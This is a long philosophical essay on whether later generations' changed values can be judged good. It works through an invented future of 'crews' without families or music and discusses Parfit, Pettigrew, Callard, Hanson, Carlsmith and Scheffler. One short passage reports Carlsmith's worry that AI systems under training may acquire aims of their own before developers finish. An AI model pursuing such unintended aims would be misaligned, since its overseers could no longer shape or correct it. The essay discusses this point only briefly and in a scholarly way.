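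Failing the reversal test is weaker evidence of bias when good reasons are hard to put into words. Suppose half the people who object to some change are biased, and 80% of the biased ones can't justify the present level. If 30% of the unbiased ones can't either, a failure raises the probability that a person is biased from 50% to 73%, but if 60% of them can't, it rises only to 57%. People find it especially hard to give reasons for final values, and someone who can't explain why friendship matters isn't showing much sign of bias. So a failure is probably weaker evidence when the objection concerns final values than when it concerns school hours or the height of buildings.

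If someone gives up an objection after considering the opposite change, Bostrom and Ord infer that status quo bias had affected the original judgement. This is better evidence of bias than a failure to answer, because the objector no longer accepts the judgement either. It isn't conclusive, since people can also give up a good objection when they can't think of a reply.

Grace would probably pass the test when she objects to a world where a number grows and nobody experiences anything, because she would presumably welcome more enjoyment than there is now rather than defend the present amount. Someone would fail if they objected to the crews because they think sisters should matter exactly as much as they do in 2026, but couldn't say why. Other people could reasonably give that objection less weight. To find out whether the crews are right about sisters, they would still have to ask what life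 is like for a child who grows up in a crew.

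## Whose values should judge a change in values

A parent today and someone raised in a crew could agree on every fact about a crew child's day and still disagree about whether the childhood was good. The scores below are invented.

| Judged by | World with families and music | The crews' world | The change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values people hold before the change | 80 | 30 | Loss of 50 |
| Values people hold after it | 40 | 75 | Gain of 35 |

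The endpoint formula works with either row.

If we judge by the earlier values, the crews' world is a loss. But a slaveholding society judging by its own values would also have counted abolition as a loss. If we judge by the later values, nearly every lasting change is a gain, because people mostly approve of the values they have. We could instead require both sides to agree, but then each would have a veto. Present people would block the move to crews, and the crews would block any move back, so whichever way of life came first would stay, whether it was good or bad.

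Another possible standard is reflective endorsement, which asks whether the earlier people would approve of the change after learning the facts and thinking it through. Or there may be a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anybody thinks, in which case both rows could be wrong.

### What the Greeks would say

Hanson often points out that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force Greek values on everyone who came later. This seems to imply that people now shouldn't force their values on their own descendants. Carlsmith thinks this gladness proves very little, because almost anyone is glad that the process that produced them didn't produce someone with different values instead. If humanity mistakenly filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would also be glad that nobody had interfered.

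The crews' contentment still matters, since it is part of how well their lives go, but it doesn't show that their values are better than the ones they replaced.

Carlsmith thinks it is more useful to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that their descendants' values changed. Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. On one traditional view, he would come to agree that this is wrong if somebody could explain why. On that view, if he had somehow prevented abolition for ever, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. The change itself guarantees that the descendants will be glad of it, but not that Aristotle would agree.

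But Aristotle was a free man, and the people whom Greeks enslaved presumably needed less persuading to oppose slavery. People in the same society disagree, so "the values people hold before the change" are not a single set. Some people alive today would also prefer a crew to their own family.

Hanson tells the history differently, with reason playing little part in how values changed. Carlsmith reads him as claiming both that the Greeks would be horrified by present values even after reflection, and that people now should follow the Greeks' example and mostly leave later values alone. Anyone who accepts both claims should expect a future that would horrify them even if they understood it fully, and Carlsmith asks why that would be good. Appealing to moral truth doesn't help if people discover it through careful reflection, because Hanson has already assumed that reflection ends in horror.

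Hanson could avoid this by giving up the claim about horror and keeping the claim about causes. Even if slavery had ended only because machines became cheaper than slaves, Aristotle might still have come to agree that it should end. If Hanson is right about the causes, such agreement was partly luck, and nobody can count on it next time. But without the claim about horror, his comparison between strange human descendants and AIs with alien values is much weaker, because descendants whose values people now would endorse after enough thought are not very alien.

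### Where reflection leads

Reflective endorsement would be a much better standard if people who started with different values ended up agreeing after reflection. In a 2024 lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith describes the view that intelligent minds in general would not. On this view, advanced aliens would probably share our mathematics, but a being that cared only about paperclips would reflect on which bent pieces of metal count as paperclips and never come to care about people. If human beings don't converge either, people now and the crews could both reflect for a thousand years and the table would stay much the same.

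A moral truth would settle which row was right, but people would still need some way to recognise it. Carlsmith leans against such truths but doesn't rule them out, and he thinks this problem is the strongest objection to them. He adds that how people know about mathematics is also puzzling, so the objection may be weaker than it seems.

Even someone who is sure that there are moral truths has to rely on what they now believe those truths to be. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, notes that nobody can honestly say "this is true, but I don't believe it", though they can say that they once believed otherwise or may do so later. Someone who expects to grow wiser and can predict a particular change of mind has in effect changed their mind already, while someone who expects their judgement to decay will keep trusting their earlier beliefs. Parfit thinks both happen, and gives the example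 of many poets who make worse and worse selections of their own poems for successive editions.

This gives people a way to use a forecast of later approval. A prediction that the crews will approve of crews is not by itself a reason to approve of them now, but it becomes a fairly good one if people expect the crews to approve because they have compared thousands of childhoods of both kinds and found that children in crews are less often lonely.

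Parfit also takes seriously the worry that it is arrogant to assume that one's own present values are the best. Someone who acted on this worry would give equal weight to the values of everyone who is equally likely to be right. But it also seems absurd to tell people not to value more what they do value more, and Parfit says he is drawn to both views.

### When one person's values change

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in cases where one person's values change over time. Parfit uses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. He could treat both sets of values as mere preferences and avoid signing petitions that might embarrass him at 45. Parfit thinks that giving both sets equal weight would be irrational if the young man regards his future values as worthless.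 When a choice rests on ideals, a rational person gives priority to the ideals they now accept.

Parfit's example is a nineteenth-century Russian with socialist ideals who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man he has become as someone else. In middle age he loses them and asks her to let him revoke the document.

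Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it, just as a general's new order replaces his old one. This may not hold when something clouds the person's judgement, as when a smoker begs for cigarettes, but the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit argues that the Russian's wife might still reasonably refuse to treat her promise as cancelled. She made it to the young man she married, and she may feel that that young man no longer exists and so can't release her.

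Sympathy with the peasants may explain much of why earlier values seem to have special authority. In a version with the values reversed, a young landowner who despises peasants signs a document that will evict them all, and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. At 45 he has become kinder and asks her to tear it up. Few people would want her to keep the promise. The order of events is the same in both stories, so which values came first can't be all that matters.

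Judging a change by later approval is also difficult within a single life. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. Pettigrew describes a problem that she and Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which steer people by changing how they encounter their options. One way to check whether a nudge was legitimate is to see whether the person approves of it afterwards. But someone nudged into having a child, for example, may approve only because parenthood has changed what they value, so their approval has the same weakness as our gladness about the Greeks.

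### Averaging over a life

Pettigrew faced this problem when deciding whether to adopt a child. He might prefer to stay childless given his values at the time, but prefer to have the child given the values he would hold as a father. He came to think that he should treat himself as a group of past, present and future selves who want different things. Pettigrew (2018) rejects three other solutions in *Choosing for Changing Selves*: that a person's values never really change, that people should decide by how much they value having certain values, and that there is one true set of values to use.

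His own method, as Pettigrew summarises it, uses a person's present beliefs about what will happen, together with a weighted average of what all their selves value:

value of an outcome = a × U(past) + b × U(present) + c × U(future)

Each U is the score that one self gives the outcome, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. If there are several past or future selves, each gets its own weight.

Pettigrew proposed this for individuals, but the table shows what would happen if a civilisation tried it. If present values get a weight of w and the crews' values get the rest, the change is worth 35(1 − w) − 50w, which is positive when w is below 41%. If every person counts equally and the crews' way of life lasts for ten generations of the same size as ours, w is 9% and the change is worth about 27. The crews' values would outweigh ours mainly because there were more of them than of us, and the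 values of beings who loved suffering could outweigh ours in the same way.

The result also depends on whether the crews' values count in a world where there are no crews. Suppose they don't, and that without the change later people would keep present values. The world with families then scores 80 and the crews' world scores 30w + 75(1 − w), which is at most 75, so the world with families scores higher whatever the weight. People would therefore have to decide whether the values of merely possible people count before they could use the average, and that is close to the question they wanted to settle with the average.

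A University of Bristol description of Pettigrew's project compares his task to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea level. The comparison is not quite right, because the scientists' judgements can eventually be checked against the actual sea level, while there may be no comparable fact for selves or generations with different final values. If there isn't, an average of their values is a compromise between them rather than a better estimate of anything.

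### Reaching for values one does not yet have

Callard describes a kind of change in which a person already favors the values they will later hold. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Aspiration*, she defines aspiration as the extended process of rationally coming to value something new for its own sake. An aspirant might be someone who suspects that classical music has a value they can't yet hear, and who keeps making the effort to listen. A man who trains himself to enjoy exercise because he wants to be healthy isn't aspiring in her sense, since he already values health. A woman who works hard for a career she already wants isn't aspiring either.

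Hanson wonders whether such people change their values or only discover them. Someone who thinks he hates mushrooms may enjoy a brown sauce, learn what was in it, and admit that he likes mushrooms. Callard replies that one could describe learning geometry the same way, as Plato did when he thought that people recollect truths they saw in a past life. She doesn't much mind calling it discovery, and Hanson isn't convinced that the difference matters.

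When people judge a change across generations, it matters whether the change is a discovery or a new value. If the crews have discovered something that people would always have loved had they tried it, then the top row of the table rests on ignorance, and people now would probably endorse the change on reflection. If the crews have acquired a value that people now could never share, the top row may stay the same however much those people learn.

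Hanson and Callard return to the subject in Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?* Hanson thinks people should be ready to doubt everything in their heads, because most of it got there quickly and carelessly. People can test one value while holding others fixed, as they test one belief against others. They might notice that a value has horrible consequences, or that it makes them choose differently in cases that seem alike. Callard thinks such tests rarely reach people's deepest values, because those are what they test the others against. In her view, people change their own values mainly by addition. They come to appreciate more fully something they already dimly value, and other things fade into the background.

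Hanson objects that Callard has picked one of many ways people change, and he is right that people also change through the company they keep. But her account does raise a good question about what the crews came to care about instead of music. The change looks like aspiration if they grew absorbed in a new art that some people had glimpsed and struggled to understand, but not if they lost interest in music and nothing took its place.

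Aspiration can still lead to bad values. A recruit may sense something noble in a cruel movement and work for years to feel it fully. His effort shows that he took part in changing his values, but not that the new ones were worth having.

### From a life to a civilisation

Parfit's arguments carry over fairly well to history, because he thinks a person's identity is much like a nation's. Each consists of connections over time, some of which can vary in strength. He compares dividing the Russian's life into two selves with dividing Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union. He also finds it plausible that a promise binds people less when their connections to their earlier selves have weakened. If so, commitments people make now would hardly bind the crews.

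Callard gives the spread of literacy as a large-scale example. For a long time only a small elite could read and write, and then some people began to push for everyone to learn. She hopes that what she calls conceptual literacy, the ability to think and talk clearly about one's own life, will spread in a similar way. A society can evidently aspire to something most of its members can't yet appreciate, though the people who begin the effort may not live to see whether it was worth it.

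The authority that people have over their own lives doesn't carry over to generations. The young landowner and the middle-aged one share a life, and most of us think a person may take some risks with their own future. A generation that fixes the values of later ones takes risks with other people's futures. The Russian will reach middle age whatever he signs, but a generation's choices also affect which people will be alive in five hundred years, because they affect who meets whom in the meantime.

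### The right to steer later values

Hanson's view that a civilisation owes its descendants some freedom to choose is partly about fairness, and Carlsmith's point about the Greeks doesn't undermine that part. Someone can believe that each generation should leave the next as free as it would itself have wanted to be, without claiming that this leads to better values. But every generation chooses its values starting from whatever parents, institutions and chance have given it.

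In *The Abolition of Man*, whose argument Carlsmith examines, C. S. Lewis feared that one generation would eventually take control of this process. He thought every new power over nature gives some people power over others, and earlier generations power over later ones. In the end a few hundred people, whom he calls the conditioners, might decide what everyone after them would value. Parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but traditionally they passed on a moral law that they believed applied to themselves too. Lewis compares them to old birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners would believe in no such law, and would treat later generations as a poultry-keeper treats chickens.

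Letting everyone now alive vote on what future people should value wouldn't remove the imbalance. With eight billion voters and 10^16 future people, the estimate Greaves used, each voter would be deciding for more than a million others.

Lewis also thought that the conditioners would have no basis for their choice. They couldn't use their sense of duty to decide whether later people should have one, because duty itself would be in question. Carlsmith answers that they could simply use the values they have. They could refuse to make people love cruelty instead of joy, for example, because they love joy and don't want a world full of cruelty. This is much the same as Hanson's way of testing one value by others, and it is hard to see what else anyone could do, since even people who believe in a moral law have to go by their present understanding of it.

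Carlsmith accepts that there can be tyranny over the future, but he denies that all steering is tyranny. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. Someone diverts it to a different button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is very happy to exist. Alice never exists, so nobody has altered her brain without her consent. Lewis treats choosing who will exist as the same as changing someone who already does.

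Carlsmith says that Bob isn't a slave either. Whoever diverted the boulder may have known exactly what Bob would do, but Bob still thinks and chooses for himself, and nobody threatens him. If you learned that some powerful being had created you because it knew you would pursue your present goals, you would still be as free to quit your job and join the circus as you were before.

That answers the charge of slavery well, but it permits too much unless something else constrains the choice. Carlsmith points out that a dictator could fill the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime, without altering anybody's brain. People might also create someone who resents the values they chose, or someone whom everybody else has to live with but didn't want. Carlsmith also concedes that it is difficult to build a consistent ethics on the difference between people who exist and people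 who only might exist.

The boulder example is also less like ordinary history than it first appears, because people aren't born with a finished set of values. Nearly any policy will affect who is alive in five hundred years, so steering the distant future can look like choosing Bob over Alice. But the same newborn could grow up in a family or in a crew, and the adults who decide which are shaping somebody who already exists.

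Parents can't usefully ask a young child's permission to shape the child's values. Carlsmith imagines a parent who teaches a child to share, then worries that the child may be a follower of Ayn Rand at heart, who would despise such lessons on reflection. There may not yet be a fact about whether the child is. Carlsmith describes a young child as partly a person with a will and partly clay that adults have to help shape. Parents can't rely entirely on what the child would endorse on reflection, because how they raise the child helps determine what the child will later endorse.

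When people's values have already formed, Carlsmith thinks it matters whether they consent to a change, understand what they are agreeing to, and can refuse. The method matters too. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. Even someone who knew the moral truth shouldn't pin others down and rewire them until they saw it.

Carlsmith allows exceptions in defence of others. If a Nazi is about to kill five children and the only way to stop him is a dart that will permanently make him kind, Carlsmith thinks it is permissible to fire. The justification is the murders the Nazi is about to commit, not how different his values are, so nobody may fire the dart at a law-abiding neighbour who stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden. By the same reasoning, people could use force to stop crews from seizing other people's children,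 but not to make the crews care about music.

The same distinction makes Carlsmith uneasy about how developers train AI systems. They adjust a system over and over, rather than creating a finished mind with the right values in one step, and the system may acquire aims of its own before they finish. Carlsmith thinks that if such a system matters morally, training it could be more like altering Alice than like choosing Bob.

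Carlsmith argues that if we don't try to steer the values of later generations, they still won't be free to invent themselves, because chance, natural selection and whoever else is trying to influence them will shape their values. He sees no reason why those influences should always be more legitimate than our own. He still urges great caution, and wants civilisation to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice.

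So the freedom that Hanson wants for descendants could be the ability to examine and change what they have inherited, since it can't be freedom from all influence. The crews grew up without music, but they still have the recordings, and a few of them could learn to listen. If their ancestors had designed them to be unable to enjoy music, they might be just as content, but they could not find out what they were missing.

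## Whether it makes sense to care about a future one will never see

Nobody alive today will learn whether the crews listen to the old recordings, so some people conclude that it makes no sense to care. They might mean that wishes about the far future are irrational, or only that nobody gains anything when such a wish comes true.

### What consistency requires

Decision theorists study how a person's beliefs and preferences should fit together. Their standard theory is a minimal account of rationality that does not cover which desires are appropriate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). It requires that a person can compare any two options. It also requires that if they like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, they like C at least as much as A.

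Someone breaks the second rule if they prefer families to crews, crews to an empty planet, and an empty planet to families. Suppose they expect a future with crews, and somebody who controls the future offers them swaps. They would pay a little to get families instead, a little more to swap families for an empty planet, and more again to swap that for crews, which leaves them with the future they first expected and less money.

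Nothing in these rules mentions a date. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version, people have preferences about propositions, each of which is a set of possible worlds. "It will rain this afternoon" is one proposition, and "people will still sing in five hundred years" is another. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways it could come true:

Des(p) = sum of Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

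Here each pᵢ is one way for p to come true, and P(pᵢ | p) is its probability if p is true. Suppose that if crews replace families, there is a 70% chance of a version worth 30 and a 30% chance of a version worth −20. The prospect is then worth 15. The calculation would be the same if the change came next Tuesday, so a person can coherently rank whole histories of the world, including what happens after their own death.

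Hanson might object that nobody gets to choose between histories. That would matter if preferences were just patterns of choice, as many economists assume. Most philosophers think a preference is a judgement that explains choices, and people can make judgements about options they will never have. Those judgements may still be too vague to rank very strange futures.

Consistency is a low standard, and someone who wanted as much suffering as possible could meet it. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, quotes the passage in which David Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Hume added that it wouldn't be contrary to reason to choose his own ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest unease. He thought reason could fault a preference only if it rested on a false belief or led someone to choose means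 that wouldn't work.

If Hume is right, it isn't an error of reasoning to care more about the crews than about your own comfort, or to not care about the crews at all. Two people who differ on this can still argue about whose values are better, but neither would be right to call the other irrational.

### A stranger on a train

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows they will never meet again. In a similar case, he meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and wants them to recover, which they do, long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting. Some theories of welfare hold that a person's life goes better whenever one of their wishes comes true. These theories imply that the recovery was good for Parfit, which he finds implausible.

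A woman who hopes that people will still sing in five hundred years is in much the same position. If they do, her own life probably won't be any better for it. If she gave up her holidays to fund a music archive, she would be wrong to think of this as an investment in her own welfare.

But she needn't think of it that way. Parfit wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, and the stranger did recover. His example shows that getting what we want isn't always good for us. It doesn't show that he was wrong to want the recovery. If it did, we would also be wrong to wish people well whenever we were about to lose touch with them.

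Parfit notes that some desires depend on our continuing to have them. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if they still feel like it by then. But he wants the stranger to succeed even if he has stopped thinking about her. Wishes about music can have conditions too. Someone who wants singing to continue only as long as people enjoy it has no complaint against the crews, who don't enjoy it. It is asking for much more to want singing to continue whether or not anyone enjoys it.

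### Wishes that outlive the person who had them

Philosophers disagree about whether anything that happens after a person's death can be good or bad for that person. Followers of Epicurus say it can't, because the dead experience nothing and are no longer there to harm. Their opponents reply that a harm doesn't have to be felt. A man whose friends secretly despise him seems worse off even if he never finds out. They add that the victim of a posthumous harm is the person as they were when alive, spending years on something that was going to fail.

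Parfit discusses a parent who tries to give his children a good start in life, but whose children become miserable after he dies. The parent has failed at one of the things he cared about most. If this failure would have been bad for him had he been alive and unaware of it, it seems odd to deny that it is bad for him just because he is dead.

This argument works best for people who have put a lot of their lives into something. The founder of a choir school might have an interest in what happens to it after her death, but someone who merely hopes that singing survives probably doesn't. Both can still want what they care about to survive, whether or not people can be harmed after they die.

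### Discounting by date

Someone could accept all this and still care less about the crews because they are five hundred years away. This may be ordinary caution. Podgorski points out that dinner at a favourite restaurant tonight is a safer prospect than a voucher for next year, when the restaurant may have closed. Pure time bias, by contrast, means giving an event less weight because of when it happens, even if it is just as certain and just as good.

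Suppose a person's welfare counts for 1% less with each year that separates them from us. One person today then counts for as much as 152 people living five hundred years from now, or about 540 million people living two thousand years from now. These preferences can be consistent, and economists often use models that discount the future at a constant rate.

The usual complaint against such preferences is that they are arbitrary. Podgorski's example is Garfield, who would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, even though he knows that pain feels the same on both days. Similarly, a headache in the crews' century would hurt as much as one today. But a follower of Hume can answer that basic preferences don't need reasons, so Garfield is strange but not irrational.

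The complaint also applies to a preference that most people think is sensible. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn’t Rationally Evaluable*, quotes Parfit's story of a patient who wakes in hospital with no memory of the last few hours. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, without anaesthetic, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. He hopes he had the ten-hour operation, although this would mean nine more hours of pain in his life. If the date of a pain can't affect how much it matters, his hope is as irrational as preferring a small pleasure now to a larger one later.

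Phillips agrees with Parfit that it is hard to condemn the preference for nearer pleasures while excusing the patient's preference. She suggests that preferences between past and future experiences can't be judged rational or irrational, so philosophers can condemn the preference for nearer pleasures without having to defend the patient's.

Podgorski and Phillips discuss people's own pleasures and pains, so their arguments apply to the crews only by extension. If pure time bias is irrational, people shouldn't discount the crews for being distant in time. If it is merely permissible, they may discount the crews but don't have to. Concern for the distant future would be a mistake only if reason required people to favour nearer dates, and that claim is much harder to defend.

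### An asteroid and an infertile world

In his lectures *The Afterlife*, later published in the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that people already care a great deal about what happens after they die. He uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die.

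Scheffler expects most people to be deeply dismayed by the asteroid, even though they won't be there to see it, and he infers that they care about more than their own experiences. Few would add up the joy and suffering it would prevent before deciding whether to mind. He also thinks much of what they do would seem less worth doing. Cancer researchers, for example, might lose heart, because a cure may be decades away and would help people only until the asteroid arrived.

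Part of the dismay would come from the early deaths of friends and children, so Scheffler turns to a case without them, P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. No woman in the novel has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Nobody dies early, but the people now alive will be the last. Even food, music and sex have lost most of their appeal. Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail, but he finds it plausible that people in this situation would lose confidence in the value of many activities.

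Scheffler observes that everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, yet people don't treat this as a catastrophe. He argues that they would if nobody were born to replace them. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

A simpler explanation is that the last people alive would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler replies that the prospect would still be terrible even if well-programmed robots could provide the care. He also imagines a drug that would make people falsely believe humanity would continue, so that their activities would matter to them again. He thinks that people offered the drug would still want there to be future people, and would not consider the drug as good as a real future for humanity, because they might feel that their renewed confidence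 would be a mistake.

His evidence is a novel and his own guesses about how people would react. In Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson guesses the opposite. He says that people in real disasters cooperate more than people in disaster films, and he expects the last generation to be sad but unusually high-minded. Callard answers that an outside threat can bring friends together, but knowing that nobody will come after them might not.

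Even if Scheffler correctly predicts how people would react, they might be overreacting. *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) argues that they might find enough other meaningful projects to make up for the ones they lost, so their lives need not be worse overall. It could still be appropriate for them to lament the end of humanity.

The philosopher Mark Johnston, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, doubts the comparison between humanity's future and the people we love. The Big Bang was also necessary for everything we value, but nobody would say that it matters more to us than our children do. Scheffler anticipated this sort of objection and answered that people also care about humanity's future for its own sake, which leaves open how much they care.

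Johnston suggests a more direct test, in which everyone you love is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can free them, but if you do, a device will wipe out humanity after they have all died natural deaths. Even this test isn't quite fair, because the strangers so greatly outnumber your friends that a little concern for people in general might decide your choice. Johnston gives a more balanced version, in which the people you care about make up half of humanity, and admits that he doesn't know what he would choose.

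We can also learn little from Scheffler's scenarios about whether people care about distant centuries, because in both humanity ends within about a lifetime. He mentions the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. The scene is funny because hardly anyone is troubled by an ending billions of years away. Scheffler thinks people need humanity to last for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after their deaths, but not for ever. As Johnston points out, a few more generations might be enough to keep them motivated. So the scenarios are good evidence that people care about their successors, but weak evidence that they care about the world of the crews.

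### Callard's pyramid scheme

In a March 2020 essay for *The Point*, Callard wrote that the thought of her sons' generation being the last filled her with "childlike panic". She therefore understands Scheffler's view but thinks "he had better be wrong", because some generation will be the last.

She compares humanity to a pyramid scheme. If people's lives have meaning only because others will follow, the last generation's lives have none. The generation before it is followed only by people whose lives are meaningless, so its lives are meaningless too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, including ours.

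The argument is valid if the whole value of a life comes from later lives, but even a small contribution from a life's own joys changes the result. Suppose the value of a generation's life is 10% of the value of its own joys plus 90% of the value of the next generation's life. If each generation's joys are worth 100, the last generation's life is worth 10, the one before it 19, and the one before that about 27. In a civilisation of ten generations, life in the first is worth about 65. If people's own joys count for nothing, every generation's life is worth zero, however many generations there are.

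Hanson first replies that nobody needs to know which generation is the last. He compares this to a game in which two players do best overall by cooperating, but each can gain by cheating. If they know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, or therefore in the round before, and so on back to the first. But if the game could end after any round, and probably won't end after the current one, they can sensibly cooperate throughout.

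This is a good answer to the worry that people will lose heart, but it doesn't solve the problem about value. Each round of the game gives the players something, whereas the lives in Callard's chain have no value of their own. Let v be the value of a life, the same in every generation. If there is a 99% chance that another generation will follow, and a life is worth only what it can expect to get from the next one, then v = 0.99v, so v must be zero. Callard also suspects that people who are far from the end are deceiving themselves about what their lives depend on.

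Hanson's other reply is that people find meaning in belonging to something larger than themselves. A father who takes his family on holiday does it for them, but he also enjoys the food and the jokes. In the same way, a person can be proud to take part in human history and want it to continue. Callard accepts that a shared pursuit like this is different from living for somebody else's benefit. She also distinguishes between thinking that life is wonderful and there should be more of it, and thinking that life has value only if something comes later.

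People who already have something good can want it to continue without making all its value depend on the future, and that seems to be the right place to draw the line. Johnston reached a similar answer in Boston Review. He uses the term "Ponzi condition" for any requirement that only an endless future could satisfy, and he argues that food, conversation, music and love bring joys that need no future to justify them.

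Callard is less confident that these will be enough. She points out that nobody would take up the violin or start building a cathedral a few hours before dying. She says she doesn't know what the last generation could care deeply about, or even whether there is an answer. She thinks humanities scholars should start preparing people for the question now.

Callard asked Hanson to suppose that the last generation really would despair. Hanson suggested that perhaps people wanted humanity to last long enough to amount to something grand, and the end came too soon. In that case the despair wouldn't spread back through every earlier generation, because humanity could reach a finite goal like this. Such a goal would also explain why people dread extinction next century but not the end of the universe.

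### The same number of people, spread over time

Hanson also asked Callard to compare two civilisations, one with a billion people in each of 10 generations and the other with a million people in each of 10,000 generations. Both have a total of ten billion people, but if a generation lasts 25 years, the first civilisation survives for 250 years and the second for 250,000.

He recalls that people clearly preferred the long-lived civilisation and found it nobler, though he isn't sure whether he ever ran a survey on this or only wrote a blog post about it. The preference interests him because people in the smaller population have far fewer contemporaries to meet. He takes it as a sign that people value connections across time. Callard thinks people prefer the long-lived civilisation because they imagine living in each one and feel safer when the end is far off.

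Both explanations fit the calculation that gives each generation's own joys a 10% share. The average life is worth almost 100 in the long civilisation but 41 in the short one, because nobody in the short one is far from the end.

But people who choose the long civilisation also choose more change. If values changed by 1% per generation, the rate Aaronson thought people would accept, the short civilisation would end with 90% of its original values. The long one would lose nearly all of them within its first thousand generations and then continue for another nine thousand.

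### How far descendants can go

Hanson asked Callard how far descendants could depart from our values before we stopped caring whether they succeeded. Some people might not mind what kind of music their descendants like, as long as they like music. Others might accept the loss of music if people still had families, careers and stories. Hanson knows many people who say they would accept any culture in human history but not a future of machine minds.

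The answer may depend on whether people look forward or back. Hanson gives the example of the transporter in *Star Trek*, which records the arrangement of a traveller's atoms, builds a copy on a planet and discards the original atoms. A philosophy teacher told him that students split about evenly on whether the person who steps out will be them. When they imagine having just stepped out, they all say that the person who stepped in was them. Hanson thinks people are similarly more willing to accept the changes that led to them than those still to come. Callard replies that this makes sense, since people looking back know much more about what happened.

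Scheffler hopes later generations will share his most important values, but he wants humanity to survive even though some of its values will change in ways he wouldn't welcome. He thinks a new species of intelligent beings might be some consolation if humans died out, though probably not as good as human survival. Johnston is stricter, and if the future held nothing but Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, he would find it at least as demoralising as extinction.

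Hanson is easier to console about the prospect of human extinction because he believes that aliens elsewhere in the universe find their own lives valuable. He compares himself to an islander who watches lava coming down the hill and remembers that people from another island once visited. He would still side with humanity against the aliens, but he isn't sure how strongly.

Callard noticed a tension between this tolerance and Hanson's answer to the pyramid scheme. That answer depends on the joys people have now, such as love and stories, to stop the scheme from collapsing, yet Hanson also asks people to be open to descendants who might have neither. Hanson gave his usual reply that such things are useful enough for some version of them to survive.

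When Callard's son was five, she told him that acting wasn't a worthwhile way to spend a life. He asked whether she would stop loving him if he became an actor.

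## Whether our values are definite enough to rank very strange futures

Hanson doubts that people's values are definite enough to settle a choice between a world with music and a world without it. Nobody has ever had to make that choice, whereas parents sometimes have to decide how to treat a child who becomes an actor.

According to Lantz, he explained this doubt to Grace with a kind of ladder. Someone who likes a particular song might not mind losing it as long as people still listened to hip hop. They might not mind losing hip hop if people still liked music. They might even accept losing music if people still enjoyed something like it that was complex, difficult and impressive and left room for skill and expression. Only someone on that top rung can accept the crews' new art in place of music. Hanson was bothered that people have no principle for deciding where to stop.

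Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. That is true, but it helps only those who already know what they value.

A person could also value several rungs at once. Suppose a woman gives a weight of 5 to her favourite song, 10 to hip hop, 40 to music and 45 to there being something like music. The crews' world keeps only the last, so it scores 45 out of 100. She no longer needs a principle for where to stop, but Hanson could fairly ask where she got the four weights.

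### What choices reveal

Economists often work out such numbers from people's choices. Say an evening at home scores 0 for this woman and a concert scores 100. Someone offers her either a guaranteed trip to the cinema or a gamble in which she goes to the concert if she wins and stays at home if she loses. If she finds the two offers equally attractive when her chance of winning is 60%, the cinema scores 60. With enough choices like this, an observer can score everything she might do that evening.

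Hanson told Grace that this method gives fairly sharp values only for actions close to the ones a person took. An invented example shows why. The woman has always listened to between five and ten hours of music a week, and her spending suggests that dropping from ten hours to five would be as bad for her as losing 10 dollars. Three simple curves fit that fact. On the first, every hour is worth the same. On the second, the value of music grows with the square root of the hours. On the third, it grows with their logarithm, so each halving is equally bad for her.

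| Hours a week, down from ten | Loss if every hour is worth the same | Loss on the square-root curve | Loss on the logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.0 dollars | 5.6 dollars | 5.1 dollars |
| 5 | 10 dollars | 10 dollars | 10 dollars |
| 1 | 18 dollars | 23 dollars | 33 dollars |
| 0 | 20 dollars | 34 dollars | No finite sum |

Between five and ten hours, the curves differ by less than a dollar, so her past choices would have to be very precise to show which one is right. At zero hours, which is how the crews live, the end of music is a minor nuisance on one curve and worse than any loss of money on another.

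More shopping data also wouldn't show whether she values hip hop, music, or anything skilled and enjoyable. All the hip hop she bought was all three, so every purchase fits every rung of the ladder. Her choices could distinguish the rungs only if she had to choose between music and an art that doesn't exist yet.

She can still imagine that choice and ask what she would prefer. Hanson says that when he tries this, he has no strong feelings or intuitions about such distant options. But many people react strongly when they imagine a world without music, and the question is whether we should give those reactions any weight.

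### A world where only a number grows

Grace replied with the example of the ledger world, where nothing happens except that a number gets bigger. According to Lantz, she was pretty sure that this world would lack whatever she cares about, even though she wasn't sure what that was.

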